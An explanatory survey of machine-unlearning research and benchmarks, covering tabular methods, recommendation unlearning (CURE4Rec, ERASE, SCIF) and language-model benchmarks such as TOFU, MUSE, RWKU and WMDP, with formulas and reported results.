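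Speed-ups also look larger when the comparison is with retraining after every deletion, as in Brophy and Lowd's experiments. European law normally gives a company a month to answer a request, so the company could collect requests and retrain once a week. If 257 requests came in that week, the basic DaRE forest would lose its average speed advantage over retraining.

Fast deletion is more useful when a company can't wait. HedgeCut changes a model while it is in service, so a user could see a deletion take effect at once. On a table the size of HIGGS, retraining separately for 20 requests would take 26 hours. Brophy and Lowd also mention a use where batching doesn't help, finding out how much each training row contributed to a prediction. With retraining, this would require more than 32,000 new models for Adult's usual training set. For privacy requests on a table of Adult's size, however,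 the objection that a company can simply retrain seems right.

### Tabular work in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on tables are limited, and many papers treat them as an extra check, as Partohaghighi and colleagues do with Adult. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) calls unlearning particularly useful for medical and purchase records but puts its Purchase100 results among its complementary experiments. In the Purchase100 tests, three existing methods removed a random 5 per cent of the rows in 2 to 32 per cent of the time needed for retraining. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds DaRE promising for complying with privacy law, though it requires considerable computing resources.

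Zhang and colleagues, whose work centers on tables, train a second network to do the unlearning. They draw 1,000 small samples from the table, train a model on each sample with and without some of its rows, and train the second network to predict how the weights change. When a real unlearning request arrives, the network predicts the weights that retraining would produce. For logistic regression, this was 630 times as fast as retraining on a table of 19,020 rows and 422,500 times as fast on HIGGS, not counting preparation time.

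The faster method gave worse results on some tables. After a small network unlearned 1,000 HIGGS rows, it classified 63 per cent of them correctly, compared with 74 per cent for the retrained network. On Sepsis, a medical table, the unlearned network predicted the same class for every row, yet its accuracy was close to that of *DeltaGrad*, an older method. Accuracy can hide such a failure when one class is much more common than the other.

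The second network can also contain traces of the people it helps to remove, because it learned from samples of the same table. Zhang and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the chance that a given row in HIGGS appears in two or more samples is below 0.4 per cent. But a row can influence the network by appearing just once, and by the same formula the chance of that is about 9 per cent. They suggest retraining the second network if necessary, which takes 5.2 seconds on HIGGS.

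## Why is recommendation tested on ratings and purchases?

A row in Adult describes a person, while a row in MovieLens records one user's star rating of one film and when they gave it. A model can learn to predict these ratings, but a streaming service mainly needs to choose 20 films to show a user from the thousands they have never rated. A common version of MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users and 3,416 films, which make about 20.6 million possible pairs, and only 5 per cent of these have a rating. The model scores the films each user hasn't rated and ranks them, highest score first.

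Many studies don't use the stars at all. Betello, Purificato and colleagues (2026), in *SURF*, count every rating as a positive example, so a film that somebody gave one star counts as one they chose. A common training rule, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), then compares a film $i$ that user $u$ rated with a film $j$ that they didn't, and minimises

$$-\ln \sigma(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}),$$

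where $\hat{y}$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is large when the unrated film scores higher. Only the order matters.

The time column lets researchers hide each user's latest choice and check how high the model ranks it. The usual measure, nDCG@20, covers the top 20 places, with higher places weighted more. With one hidden film in place $r$, the score is $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if $r$ is at most 20 and 0 otherwise, so first place scores 1 and third place 0.5.

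### How one deletion reaches other users

Matrix factorisation, one of the simplest recommendation models, gives each user and each film a list of numbers, $p_u$ and $q_i$, and uses their dot product, $p_u \cdot q_i$, as the score. Suppose Anna and Ben both rated *Alien*, and Anna withdraws her rating. Training fitted the film's numbers partly to Anna's, so without her rating, the film's numbers and Ben's score for it would be slightly different. Training also fitted Ben's numbers to the film's, so his numbers would shift too, changing his scores for other films. Deleting a photograph can also change an image classifier's other answers, but a recommendation model is designed to learn one person's tastes from other people's choices.

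In *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trace this influence in steps. They start with the deleted rating, add every rating that shares its user or film, then repeat the process with the added ratings. In MovieLens-1M, the average user has 165 ratings and the average film has 293. If every user and film were average, one deletion would reach 456 other ratings in the first step and up to 96,000, nearly a tenth of the dataset, in the second. Most of those ratings would matter very little, but a method that corrects only Anna's numbers would miss all of them.

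### MovieLens, Yelp and Amazon

MovieLens comes from a website that recommends films. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025) cites three reviews of recommendation research, in which 40, 50 and 84 per cent of the papers used it. Most versions leave out anyone with fewer than 20 ratings. Such a rule can remove up to 42 per cent of users while keeping about 95 per cent of the ratings. Most MovieLens tests therefore exclude people who try a service briefly and then want their data deleted.

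Yelp2018 contains reviews of 38,048 businesses, and 99.87 per cent of the possible user-business pairs have no review. Betello and colleagues use a different Yelp collection with almost three times as many entries, so two papers that report results on Yelp may have used different data. The Amazon sets contain product reviews and vary even more in size, from 1,274 users in one version of the Beauty set to 10.3 million in a set of book reviews. A review is only indirect evidence of a purchase, since many buyers never write one.

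### RecEraser and CURE4Rec

SISA, the exact unlearning method that trains separate models on random parts of the data, called shards, works poorly for recommendation. With ten shards, each model trains on only about a tenth of the people who share a given user's tastes. RecEraser, published in 2022, puts similar users or similar items in the same shard and keeps the shards about equal in size. It also uses a small network that learns how much weight to give each shard's model, as described in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024). *Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (2023) points out that splitting the data still cuts some of the links between similar users.

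*CURE4Rec* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for recommendation unlearning. It uses two sizes of MovieLens and a set of Amazon music ratings, and tests the removal of all the data of selected users. The table shows its results on MovieLens-1M for one matrix factorisation model, WMF, after removing randomly chosen users whose data made up 5 per cent of the training set.

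| Method | nDCG@20 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.212 | 8,693 s |
| SISA | 0.164 | 1,256 s |
| RecEraser | 0.180 | 1,654 s |
| UltraRE | 0.189 | 1,595 s |
| SCIF | 0.192 | 862 s |

UltraRE refines RecEraser. *Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning* (2023) introduced SCIF, an approximate method. SCIF takes a step similar to the Newton step for linear models, but changes only some of the weights, such as those of the users concerned.

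RecEraser recovered about a third of the quality that SISA lost, but it also made the recommendations less fair. It tends to put the most active users together, which widened the gap in quality between them and everyone else. SCIF left some traces behind. A membership inference attack was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the retrained model. For users with few links to others, the figures were 62 and 55 per cent. (The Amazon results are hard to use, because the paper gives the same retrained model an nDCG of about 0.03 in one table and 0.36 in another.)

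Users who make up 5 per cent of the data are almost certain to be spread over all ten shards, so most of RecEraser's fivefold speed-up probably came from training the shards in parallel. When Betello and colleagues instead removed single items from everyone's history, RecEraser took between 2 and 11 times as long as retraining, probably because a popular item appears in many shards.

### How large and how urgent are real requests?

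In *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues (2025) argue that CURE4Rec is far from what companies need. It covers only collaborative filtering, which here means ranking items from a user's past ratings, ignoring the order in which the ratings were made. Existing benchmarks also delete up to 5 per cent of the data at once, chosen at random, whereas real deletion requests are small, arrive one after another and often concern a particular kind of item.

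Bol, a European online shop, has more than 13 million users, so deleting 5 per cent of them would mean removing 650,000 people at once. If it ever had to do that, it would simply retrain its model. Companies already retrain between once a week and once a month, so unlearning is mainly useful for requests that can't wait for the next retraining, as with tables.

They also object that CURE4Rec's methods are only about ten times faster than retraining. The measured speed-ups range from about 4 to 16 times. Team leaders at European companies told the researchers that retraining can take up to a day. A tenfold speed-up would cut a day-long retraining to 2.4 hours, and a thousandfold speed-up would cut it to under 90 seconds.

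The criticism of size and speed is convincing, but the charge of random deletion is only partly fair, because Chen and colleagues also removed the best-connected and the least-connected users. In further experiments they deleted up to 20 per cent of the data. Neither choice resembles a real request, but the effect of a large deletion is easier to measure. Deleting one person from a dataset of millions changes average accuracy by less than the difference between two training runs.

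### The ERASE benchmark

ERASE, which Lubitzsch and colleagues released in March 2026, covers three tasks. Collaborative filtering uses ratings. Session-based recommendation predicts the next item in a visit, such as the next song, and next-basket recommendation predicts a customer's whole next shopping basket.

| Task | Dataset | Users or sessions | Interactions | What researchers remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
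| Ratings | MovieLens | 138,493 | 20.0 million | Sensitive items |
| Ratings | Food (Amazon reviews) | 7.0 million | 14.3 million | Sensitive items |
| Sessions | RSC15 (online shopping) | 9.2 million | 33.0 million | Spam |
| Sessions | Books (Amazon reviews) | 10.3 million | 29.5 million | Sensitive items |
| Sessions | 30music (music streams) | 2.8 million | 31.4 million | Sensitive items |
| Sessions | NowP (songs on social media) | 738,200 | 1.29 billion | Spam |
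| Baskets | TaFeng (groceries) | 32,266 | 0.8 million | Spam |
| Baskets | Dunnhumby (retail) | 2,500 | 2.6 million | Both |
| Baskets | Instacart (groceries) | 19,435 | 3.3 million | Sensitive items |

Three of the nine models are for ratings: matrix factorisation and two graph networks, LightGCN and SGL. Four are for sessions: the recurrent networks GRU4Rec and NARM, which read items in order; SASRec, which uses attention to weigh past items; and SR-GNN, a graph network. The other two are for baskets: Sets2Sets, which uses attention, and DNNTSP, a graph network.

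Of the seven unlearning algorithms that ERASE tests, only SCIF was designed for recommendation. GIF, CEU and IDEA were designed for graph networks. The other three, Fanchuan, Kookmin and Seif, come from the 2023 NeurIPS competition. Kookmin resets a small share of the model's weights, Seif adds random noise to the weights, and all three end by repairing the model with retained data. ERASE leaves out RecEraser because RecEraser's running time grows with the size of the training set.

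In the first scenario, users ask the system to forget sensitive items, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction or meat for a new vegetarian. The algorithm handles one user at a time until it has removed 0.01 per cent of all interactions. In the second, fake users click on items to promote them. The researchers add fake interactions equal to 1 per cent of the training data, and the algorithm removes 256 fake users at a time.

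### How ERASE measures forgetting

For sensitive items, ERASE counts how many of the people who made a request still see such an item in their top $k$ recommendations:

$$\mathrm{Sensitive@}k = \frac{1}{|U_s|} \sum_{u \in U_s} \bigl[R_u^k \cap I_s \neq \emptyset\bigr].$$

$U_s$ is the set of users who made a request, $R_u^k$ is the top-$k$ list for user $u$, and $I_s$ is the set of sensitive items. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the list contains a sensitive item and 0 if it doesn't.

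Suppose ten people ask a supermarket to forget the alcohol they bought. After unlearning, three still have at least one alcoholic drink in their top 20 recommendations, so Sensitive@20 is 0.3. Someone with one beer in the list counts the same as someone with 15. ERASE subtracts the unlearned model's score from a retrained model's score. If the retrained model recommends alcohol to two of the ten, the difference is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, or minus 10 percentage points.

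Retraining doesn't always stop a model from recommending sensitive items, because it may still recommend a popular wine to somebody with no record of buying wine. On the Food dataset, a retrained LightGCN still recommended sensitive items to 56 per cent of the users who had asked for them to be forgotten, compared with almost none on MovieLens.

A simple filter that hides alcohol from these ten customers would reduce Sensitive@20 to zero without changing the model, so a low score does not prove that the model forgot anything. Such a filter might be the best response for someone with an addiction, since it works at once, but the model would keep the record of their drinking and might still use it to recommend cocktail glasses.

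ERASE scores spam removal by dividing the unlearned model's nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, by the retrained model's and subtracting 1. A score of −5 per cent means the unlearned model's nDCG is 5 per cent lower than the retrained model's.

### Results by task

The table shows averages over datasets and models. The sensitive-item scores are differences in percentage points, and the spam scores are relative differences in nDCG@20. Higher is better in ERASE's scoring, and "diverged" means the calculation became unstable.

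| Algorithm | Sensitive items: baskets | Sensitive items: sessions | Sensitive items: ratings | Spam: baskets | Spam: sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF | −10.4 | −6.0 | +1.2 | +1.1% | −3.8% |
| GIF | diverged | diverged | +8.4 | −27.2% | diverged |
| CEU | −20.3 | −21.8 | +1.6 | −0.3% | −14.0% |
| IDEA | −26.4 | +14.1 | +5.3 | −28.3% | diverged |
| Fanchuan | −10.6 | −9.4 | −3.5 | −5.7% | −11.7% |
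| Kookmin | −6.8 | −1.7 | +1.1 | +0.5% | −42.3% |
| Seif | −11.6 | +0.6 | +2.1 | −8.1% | −64.6% |

Some of the best scores come from models that unlearning had badly damaged. IDEA scored +14.1 on Books with a model whose nDCG had fallen to practically zero, so it rarely recommended anything useful, sensitive or not. Seif's positive score on ratings has the same cause. On MovieLens, Seif cut the nDCG@20 of matrix factorisation to 0.2 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the retrained model.

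Ratings were the easiest task. SCIF and Kookmin kept the recommendations useful and removed sensitive items about as well as retraining did. With LightGCN on MovieLens, SCIF scored 10.6 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for the retrained model. Lubitzsch and colleagues suggest that retraining ran out of time, since they stopped every run after a day. That could explain the result on MovieLens, where retraining LightGCN took over 22 hours, but not the one on Food, where retraining took less than six hours and the unlearned model still scored much higher (1.46 against 0.89 per cent). These retrained models performed so badly that they are a doubtful standard of comparison.

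On shopping-basket data, the results varied by dataset. With the DNNTSP model on Dunnhumby, SCIF came close to retraining in both recommendation quality and forgetting. On Instacart, SCIF kept most of the quality, but 82 per cent of users still saw sensitive items, compared with 37 per cent after retraining. All the other algorithms also did worse than retraining on Instacart.

In session-based recommendation, every unlearning algorithm lost about two thirds or more of the retrained model's nDCG on Books, whichever recommendation model it was applied to. On 30music, SCIF kept almost all of the nDCG but showed sensitive items to more users than retraining did. The sensitive-item figures need checking, because for GRU4Rec they are identical to two decimal places for SCIF, Kookmin and Seif, even though SCIF's model worked well and Seif's was useless.

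The spam test on baskets is not very informative because the fake purchases did hardly any damage. With Sets2Sets on Dunnhumby, the model trained on spam scored 10.07 per cent and the model retrained without it scored 9.58. Leaving the spam in would therefore have given a score about 5 per cent above the retrained model's, roughly the same as the results for SCIF and Kookmin.

### Results by type of model

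The spam test on RSC15 allows a comparison of four models on the same data. The table gives nDCG@20 in per cent.

| Model | Before unlearning | Retrained | SCIF | Fanchuan | Kookmin | Seif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec (recurrent) | 39.9 | 40.8 | 40.7 | 39.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| NARM (recurrent) | 39.5 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| SASRec (attention) | 34.8 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 33.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
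| SR-GNN (graph) | 41.4 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 32.8 | 33.9 | 0.0 |

Only SCIF did better than the model before the spam was unlearned. Fanchuan was close behind on three of the models but lost almost a quarter of the quality on SR-GNN. Kookmin did much better on SR-GNN than on the other models. The methods for graph networks apply only to SR-GNN, where CEU scored 13.3 and GIF and IDEA diverged.

SCIF was less successful on NowP, although its relative scores look respectable. With SASRec, spam had lowered nDCG@20 from 59.1 to 49.9 per cent, and SCIF raised it only to 50.3. It was also only 4 to 19 times as fast as retraining for each batch of fake users, about the speed that critics had found inadequate in CURE4Rec.

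Lubitzsch and colleagues consider a method ready for use if it is at least a thousand times faster than retraining and about as effective, for example within 1 per cent. Most of the algorithms failed at least one of these two criteria.

### When repeated requests break a method

An algorithm that works once can fail after hundreds of requests because each update starts from the result of the last. Seif adds noise every time, and its repair phase is too short to offset the noise that accumulates. Kookmin's resets probably damage what the model has learned about popular items, because the fake users click on those too. Kookmin did well on baskets, where there were few batches, but badly on sessions, where there were many.

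SCIF's weakness is an occasional huge update. In their 2025 trial on Instacart, Lubitzsch and colleagues used Sets2Sets and removed alcohol purchases for about 1,000 users, one at a time. The average update had a length of about 1, but a few exceeded 100, and each one damaged the starting point for all later requests. They then limited the length of an update $\Delta$ to $c = 1$:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|\Delta\|}\right)\Delta.$$

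With this limit, nDCG@20 rose from 0.131 to 0.255, close to the retrained model's 0.258, and the share of users who still saw alcohol fell from 28 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

ERASE uses a limit of 10, which the team chose after limits from 0.01 to 10 gave almost the same results on Food. That test gave little indication of which limit would be safe on other data. In another test, on part of RSC15 with GRU4Rec, SCIF's nDCG@20 was 1.6 per cent when it removed one fake user at a time, 30.5 per cent when it removed four and 33.6 per cent when it removed 64. Sensitive requests arrive one user at a time, and SCIF performed badly in that setting here, although it coped with such requests on 30music.

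Some newer methods avoid this build-up by leaving the original model unchanged. In *Explain, Then Forget*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a forgotten choice contributed to each recommendation and lower the scores accordingly. Betello and colleagues train a small second model on users connected to the forgotten item and subtract its scores from the original model's. Both approaches can improve what a user sees, but the original model still contains the data, which may not satisfy someone who asked for the data to be deleted.

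### What ERASE still simulates

ERASE uses real purchases and ratings, but a program generates the deletion requests. The requests therefore can't show which customers ask for deletion, how often they ask or whether requests tend to arrive together. The researchers also inject the spam themselves, so they know exactly which users are fake. A real security team would miss some spammers and remove some honest customers by mistake.

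The training data only shrinks during a test. In a real shop, new purchases arrive between deletion requests, and the company may add them to the model before the next deletion. ERASE also removes whole accounts only when they are fake. Its requests from real users cover only certain items, so CURE4Rec is the closer test for a customer who wants all their data deleted, despite its unrealistic numbers.

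## What do text benchmarks ask a language model to forget?

Unlearning an article from AG News or RCV1 is much like unlearning a row from a table, because each article is one training example with a known topic. A simple classifier turns the article into a list of word counts and learns to predict its topic, such as sport or business.

The classifier learns little of what an article reports, though. From a story about one company buying another, it mainly learns that words such as "merger" and "shares" suggest business news. A language model, which learns to predict the next piece of a text, may learn who bought whom and for how much. Deleting the story might not make the model forget the purchase, because dozens of other articles reported it. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) compare finding every training text behind a single fact to looking for a needle in a haystack. Forgetting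 a fact is therefore a different task from forgetting a document.

Unlearning is also harder to measure in a language model. A topic classifier picks from a fixed list, but a language model can express one fact in many ways, and a model that declines to answer a question may still answer it when it is reworded. Retraining is a bigger obstacle too. The 2023 NeurIPS competition compared hundreds of unlearned and retrained image models. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consider this too expensive for large language models. Some benchmarks therefore add the text to be forgotten in a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, which researchers can repeat without that text. Other benchmarks don't use a retrained model.

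| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Text supplied for unlearning | What it should keep | Retrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Questions and answers about them | The other authors, real authors, world facts | Yes |
| MUSE | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter books | The articles (0.8 million tokens) or the books (1.1 million) | Other articles, or a fan encyclopedia | Yes |
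| RWKU | One of 200 famous people | None | Related facts and general abilities | No |
| WMDP | Knowledge that could help an attacker | Research papers and software documents | General knowledge and conversation | No |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

### Invented authors

Maini and colleagues wanted facts that could not be in any existing model's training data, so they had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In a first attempt, the invented authors were too alike. Most were born in the 1970s, often in August, and wrote books with "echoes", "shadows" or "whispers" in the title. The team then gave GPT-4 each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs, along with words from real book titles.

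They fine-tuned two language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs. To check that the models had learned the facts, they used ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The model then has to forget some of the authors. For comparison, a researcher fine-tunes the same starting model on only the remaining authors. This takes far less compute than full retraining and is enough here because the invented facts appear nowhere else.

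TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which come from applying the same three measures to the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. The score falls sharply if any one of the nine is close to zero.

### How TOFU calculates forget quality

The score for forgetting, called forget quality, starts with the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, the researcher checks how probable the model finds a correct answer compared with wrong ones. One question asks which genre an author called Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one has the same form but names romance instead. For question $q$, the ratio is

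$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_j \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_j|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}},$$

where $\hat{a}_1$ to $\hat{a}_5$ are five wrong answers, $\tilde{a}$ is a correct one and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent prevents long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The correct answer is a rewording of the one used in training, since fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually probable.

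If the original model gives the correct answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones an average of 0.2, its truth ratio is 0.25. A model retrained without the text about Montenegro might give 0.50 and 0.45, for a ratio of 0.9. Its ratio need not be exactly 1, because some true answers are easier to guess than others. TOFU therefore compares the unlearned model's ratios over the whole forget set with the retrained model's.

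It does this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's truth ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test finds the largest gap between them,

$$D = \max_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|,$$

and turns it into a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With $n$ questions for each model, the formula in *TOFU* comes to

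$$p = 2e^{-nD^2},$$

with a maximum of 1. This p-value is the forget quality.

A high p-value counts as success here because the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from the retrained one. In most studies, researchers hope for a low p-value to show that two groups differ. Maini and colleagues use the usual threshold of 0.05. They checked the test on pairs of models that had never seen the authors in question, and the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. When they compared a model trained on everything with one trained without 20 of the authors, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

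A high p-value shows only that the test found no clear difference, and a small forget set makes differences harder to find. If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is 0.40 with two forgotten authors (40 questions), and the method passes easily. With 20 authors (400 questions), the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. Forget quality is therefore hard to compare between forget sets of different sizes.

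### What the TOFU results show

Maini and colleagues tested four simple methods: gradient ascent, two variants that combine it with training to protect the retained authors, and training the model to reply that it doesn't know. None passed on the two-author set, although the test is most lenient there. With Llama, forget quality never rose above 0.01. Some methods scored well on larger sets, but they had ruined the model. One unlearned Llama, asked about an author's future plans, began a sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running".

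Such a model can pass the forgetting test because it assigns about equally low probabilities to true and false answers, much as a retrained model might. Forget quality therefore means little without the utility score. After unlearning ten invented authors with one of the combined methods, Llama also lost much of its knowledge of the other invented authors, less of its knowledge of real authors and hardly any of its general world knowledge.

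Later methods did much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) uses the difference between two models' outputs and reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author set. On the larger sets, the answers from its method were also the closest to the retrained model's as measured by ROUGE, while the older methods mostly produced nonsense.

In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* called TOFU "the de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. But researchers don't always use it as its designers intended. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model, point out that several later studies leave out the retrained model and measure only how rarely the unlearned model reproduces the right answer. Leaving out that comparison gives up the main advantage of invented authors, since a model that refused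 every question about them would get a perfect score.

### News articles and books

TOFU's forget set is small, at most about 150,000 tokens, and consists of short answers to questions. Publishers would also want to know whether a model can still recite their text. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with BBC articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books.

They again start from models that had not been trained on the texts, then fine-tune one copy on everything and another on the retain set alone. For the news, the retain set consists of other BBC articles. For the books, it is a fan encyclopedia about the same characters and spells, so the model has to forget the novels but keep a lot of knowledge about their world.

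MUSE has six criteria. Three concern what the owner of the text would want:

- **No recitation.** The researcher gives the model the beginning of a passage and uses ROUGE to compare its continuation with the original.
- **No knowledge.** The model answers questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts of the text, and ROUGE again scores the answers.
- **No privacy leakage.** A membership inference attack tries to tell the forgotten texts from similar texts that the model never saw.

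The other three concern the company that runs the model. They cover whether the model keeps its utility, and whether the method still works with larger forget sets and with several requests in a row.

The attack judges a text by the tokens that the model found least probable. Lee and colleagues measure the attack by its AUC, where about 0.5 means that it can't separate the two groups. They then calculate

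$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

On the news data, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. The original's was close to 0, which here means that the forget set was easy to recognise as training data, so its leakage score was about −100 per cent. A large positive score indicates the opposite error, where the model assigns much lower probability to the forgotten articles than to ordinary unseen articles. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and 5 per cent.

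The table shows the news results. For the first two measures, Lee and colleagues count a score as a success if it is no higher than the retrained model's.

| Model | Recitation | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
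| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, matching original outputs | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO, matching original outputs | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |

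Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the forgotten text less probable than under the original model, with weaker updates as the probability falls. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Who's Harry Potter trains a similar copy but subtracts the change in predicted probabilities instead.

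Plain gradient ascent came closest to the privacy target, but the resulting model scored zero even on the articles it was supposed to keep. The versions that matched the original outputs on the retain set preserved much more of the model's performance, but left the forgotten articles almost as easy to detect as before. Lee and colleagues' table shows almost no change from the original model with task vectors, although their introduction says these were especially effective at removing memorised content.

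The retrained model's recitation score of 20.8 also shows why zero is the wrong target. News stories share many phrases, so a model can predict some of the next words in an article it was never trained on. After NPO with training on the retain set, the model almost never produced the right next words but still answered many questions about the same articles, so a method can evidently block an article's wording without removing its content.

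The books gave similar results. The original model continued passages almost word for word, with a recitation score of 99.8, against 14.3 for the retrained model. Gradient ascent that matched the original outputs reduced this to 16.0, but the resulting model scored only 37.2 on the fan encyclopedia, half the retrained model's 74.5.

Lee and colleagues also enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens and, in a separate test, split the larger set into four successive requests. Gradient ascent, NPO and their variants tended to reduce the model's utility more as the forget set grew and as requests accumulated.

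### Famous people

Fine-tuning lets researchers control which facts a model learns, but the model is exposed to them only briefly, at the end of its training. For RWKU, Jin and colleagues instead chose facts that models had already learned from the internet. The targets are 200 people, chosen from a list of famous people ranked by Wikipedia page views. The unlearning method receives each person's name and a short description, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues argue that a company often can't find the relevant training texts, and that giving private text to the model again could cause a second leak.

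Most unlearning methods need training data, so the researchers prompt the model to write about the person and use that text as the forget set. With gradient ascent on Llama 3, the generated text worked about as well as text from Wikipedia and did less damage to related knowledge, perhaps because it more closely matched what the model had learned.

RWKU contains 13,131 test questions about the targets. Of these, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank questions, 2,879 are ordinary questions, and 6,984 use methods such as role play, hints or another language to try to draw out the answer. A further 11,379 questions test neighbouring facts. If the model has to forget Stephen King, for example, it should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but should still know who played the main character in the film.

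The table gives average scores for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights after it forgets one person at a time. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial questions | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
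| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Training on false descriptions | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Training to say "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

The best scores for forgetting came from an instruction in the prompt, which changes none of the model's weights. This was much less effective on Phi-3, a smaller model, where the combined score on all the forget questions fell only from 51.8 to 36.0. Training the model to say it doesn't know worked on question-and-answer tests, but the model could still complete most of the fill-in-the-blank tests. Forgetting several people at once was harder, and gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people.

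Without a retrained model, nobody knows the correct scores. Zero is probably too low, since a model could get some answers right from a person's name or nationality. Maini and colleagues also doubt that celebrities are the right targets. They expect deletion requests to come mostly from private people who appear in few documents, and ask what it would mean to forget a former president. But TOFU tests the removal of facts learned in a few hours of fine-tuning, and a method that removes those may not remove facts that appeared thousands of times in a model's training data.

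### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP is about safety rather than anyone's data. It has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that a model should do badly on after unlearning. Publishing questions on truly dangerous knowledge would spread it, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote questions on knowledge that is related to the dangerous kind or comes before it. They also removed any question that experts considered sensitive. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and developing the set cost over $200,000. The preprint describes 4,157 questions, but the conference version has 3,668.

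For biology, the method trains on research papers that the question writers had used, and for computer security, on documents from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It does not train on the questions themselves. The retain set consists of ordinary Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of useful knowledge.

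In the preprint they introduce a method called CUT, which changes the model's internal activity. They record this activity for a prompt that calls the model a novice in some dangerous subject, then for one that calls it an expert, and subtract. The result, $h$, is a direction that points from expert to novice. They then train the model to minimise

$$\|M_u(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h)\|^2 + \alpha\,\|M_u(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\|^2,$$

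where $M_0$ and $M_u$ are the activity of the original and the unlearned model, $x_f$ is a text from the forget set, $x_r$ one from the retain set, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of each part. The first part pushes the model towards the novice on hazardous text, and the second keeps everything else as it was.

Each question has four choices, so random guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. MMLU, in the last column, is a common test of general knowledge in the same format.

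| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

SCRUB and SSD, which researchers also use on image classifiers, removed much less than CUT and did more damage. CUT kept most general knowledge on average across MMLU, but it caused large losses in the subjects closest to the forget set. The model lost even introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

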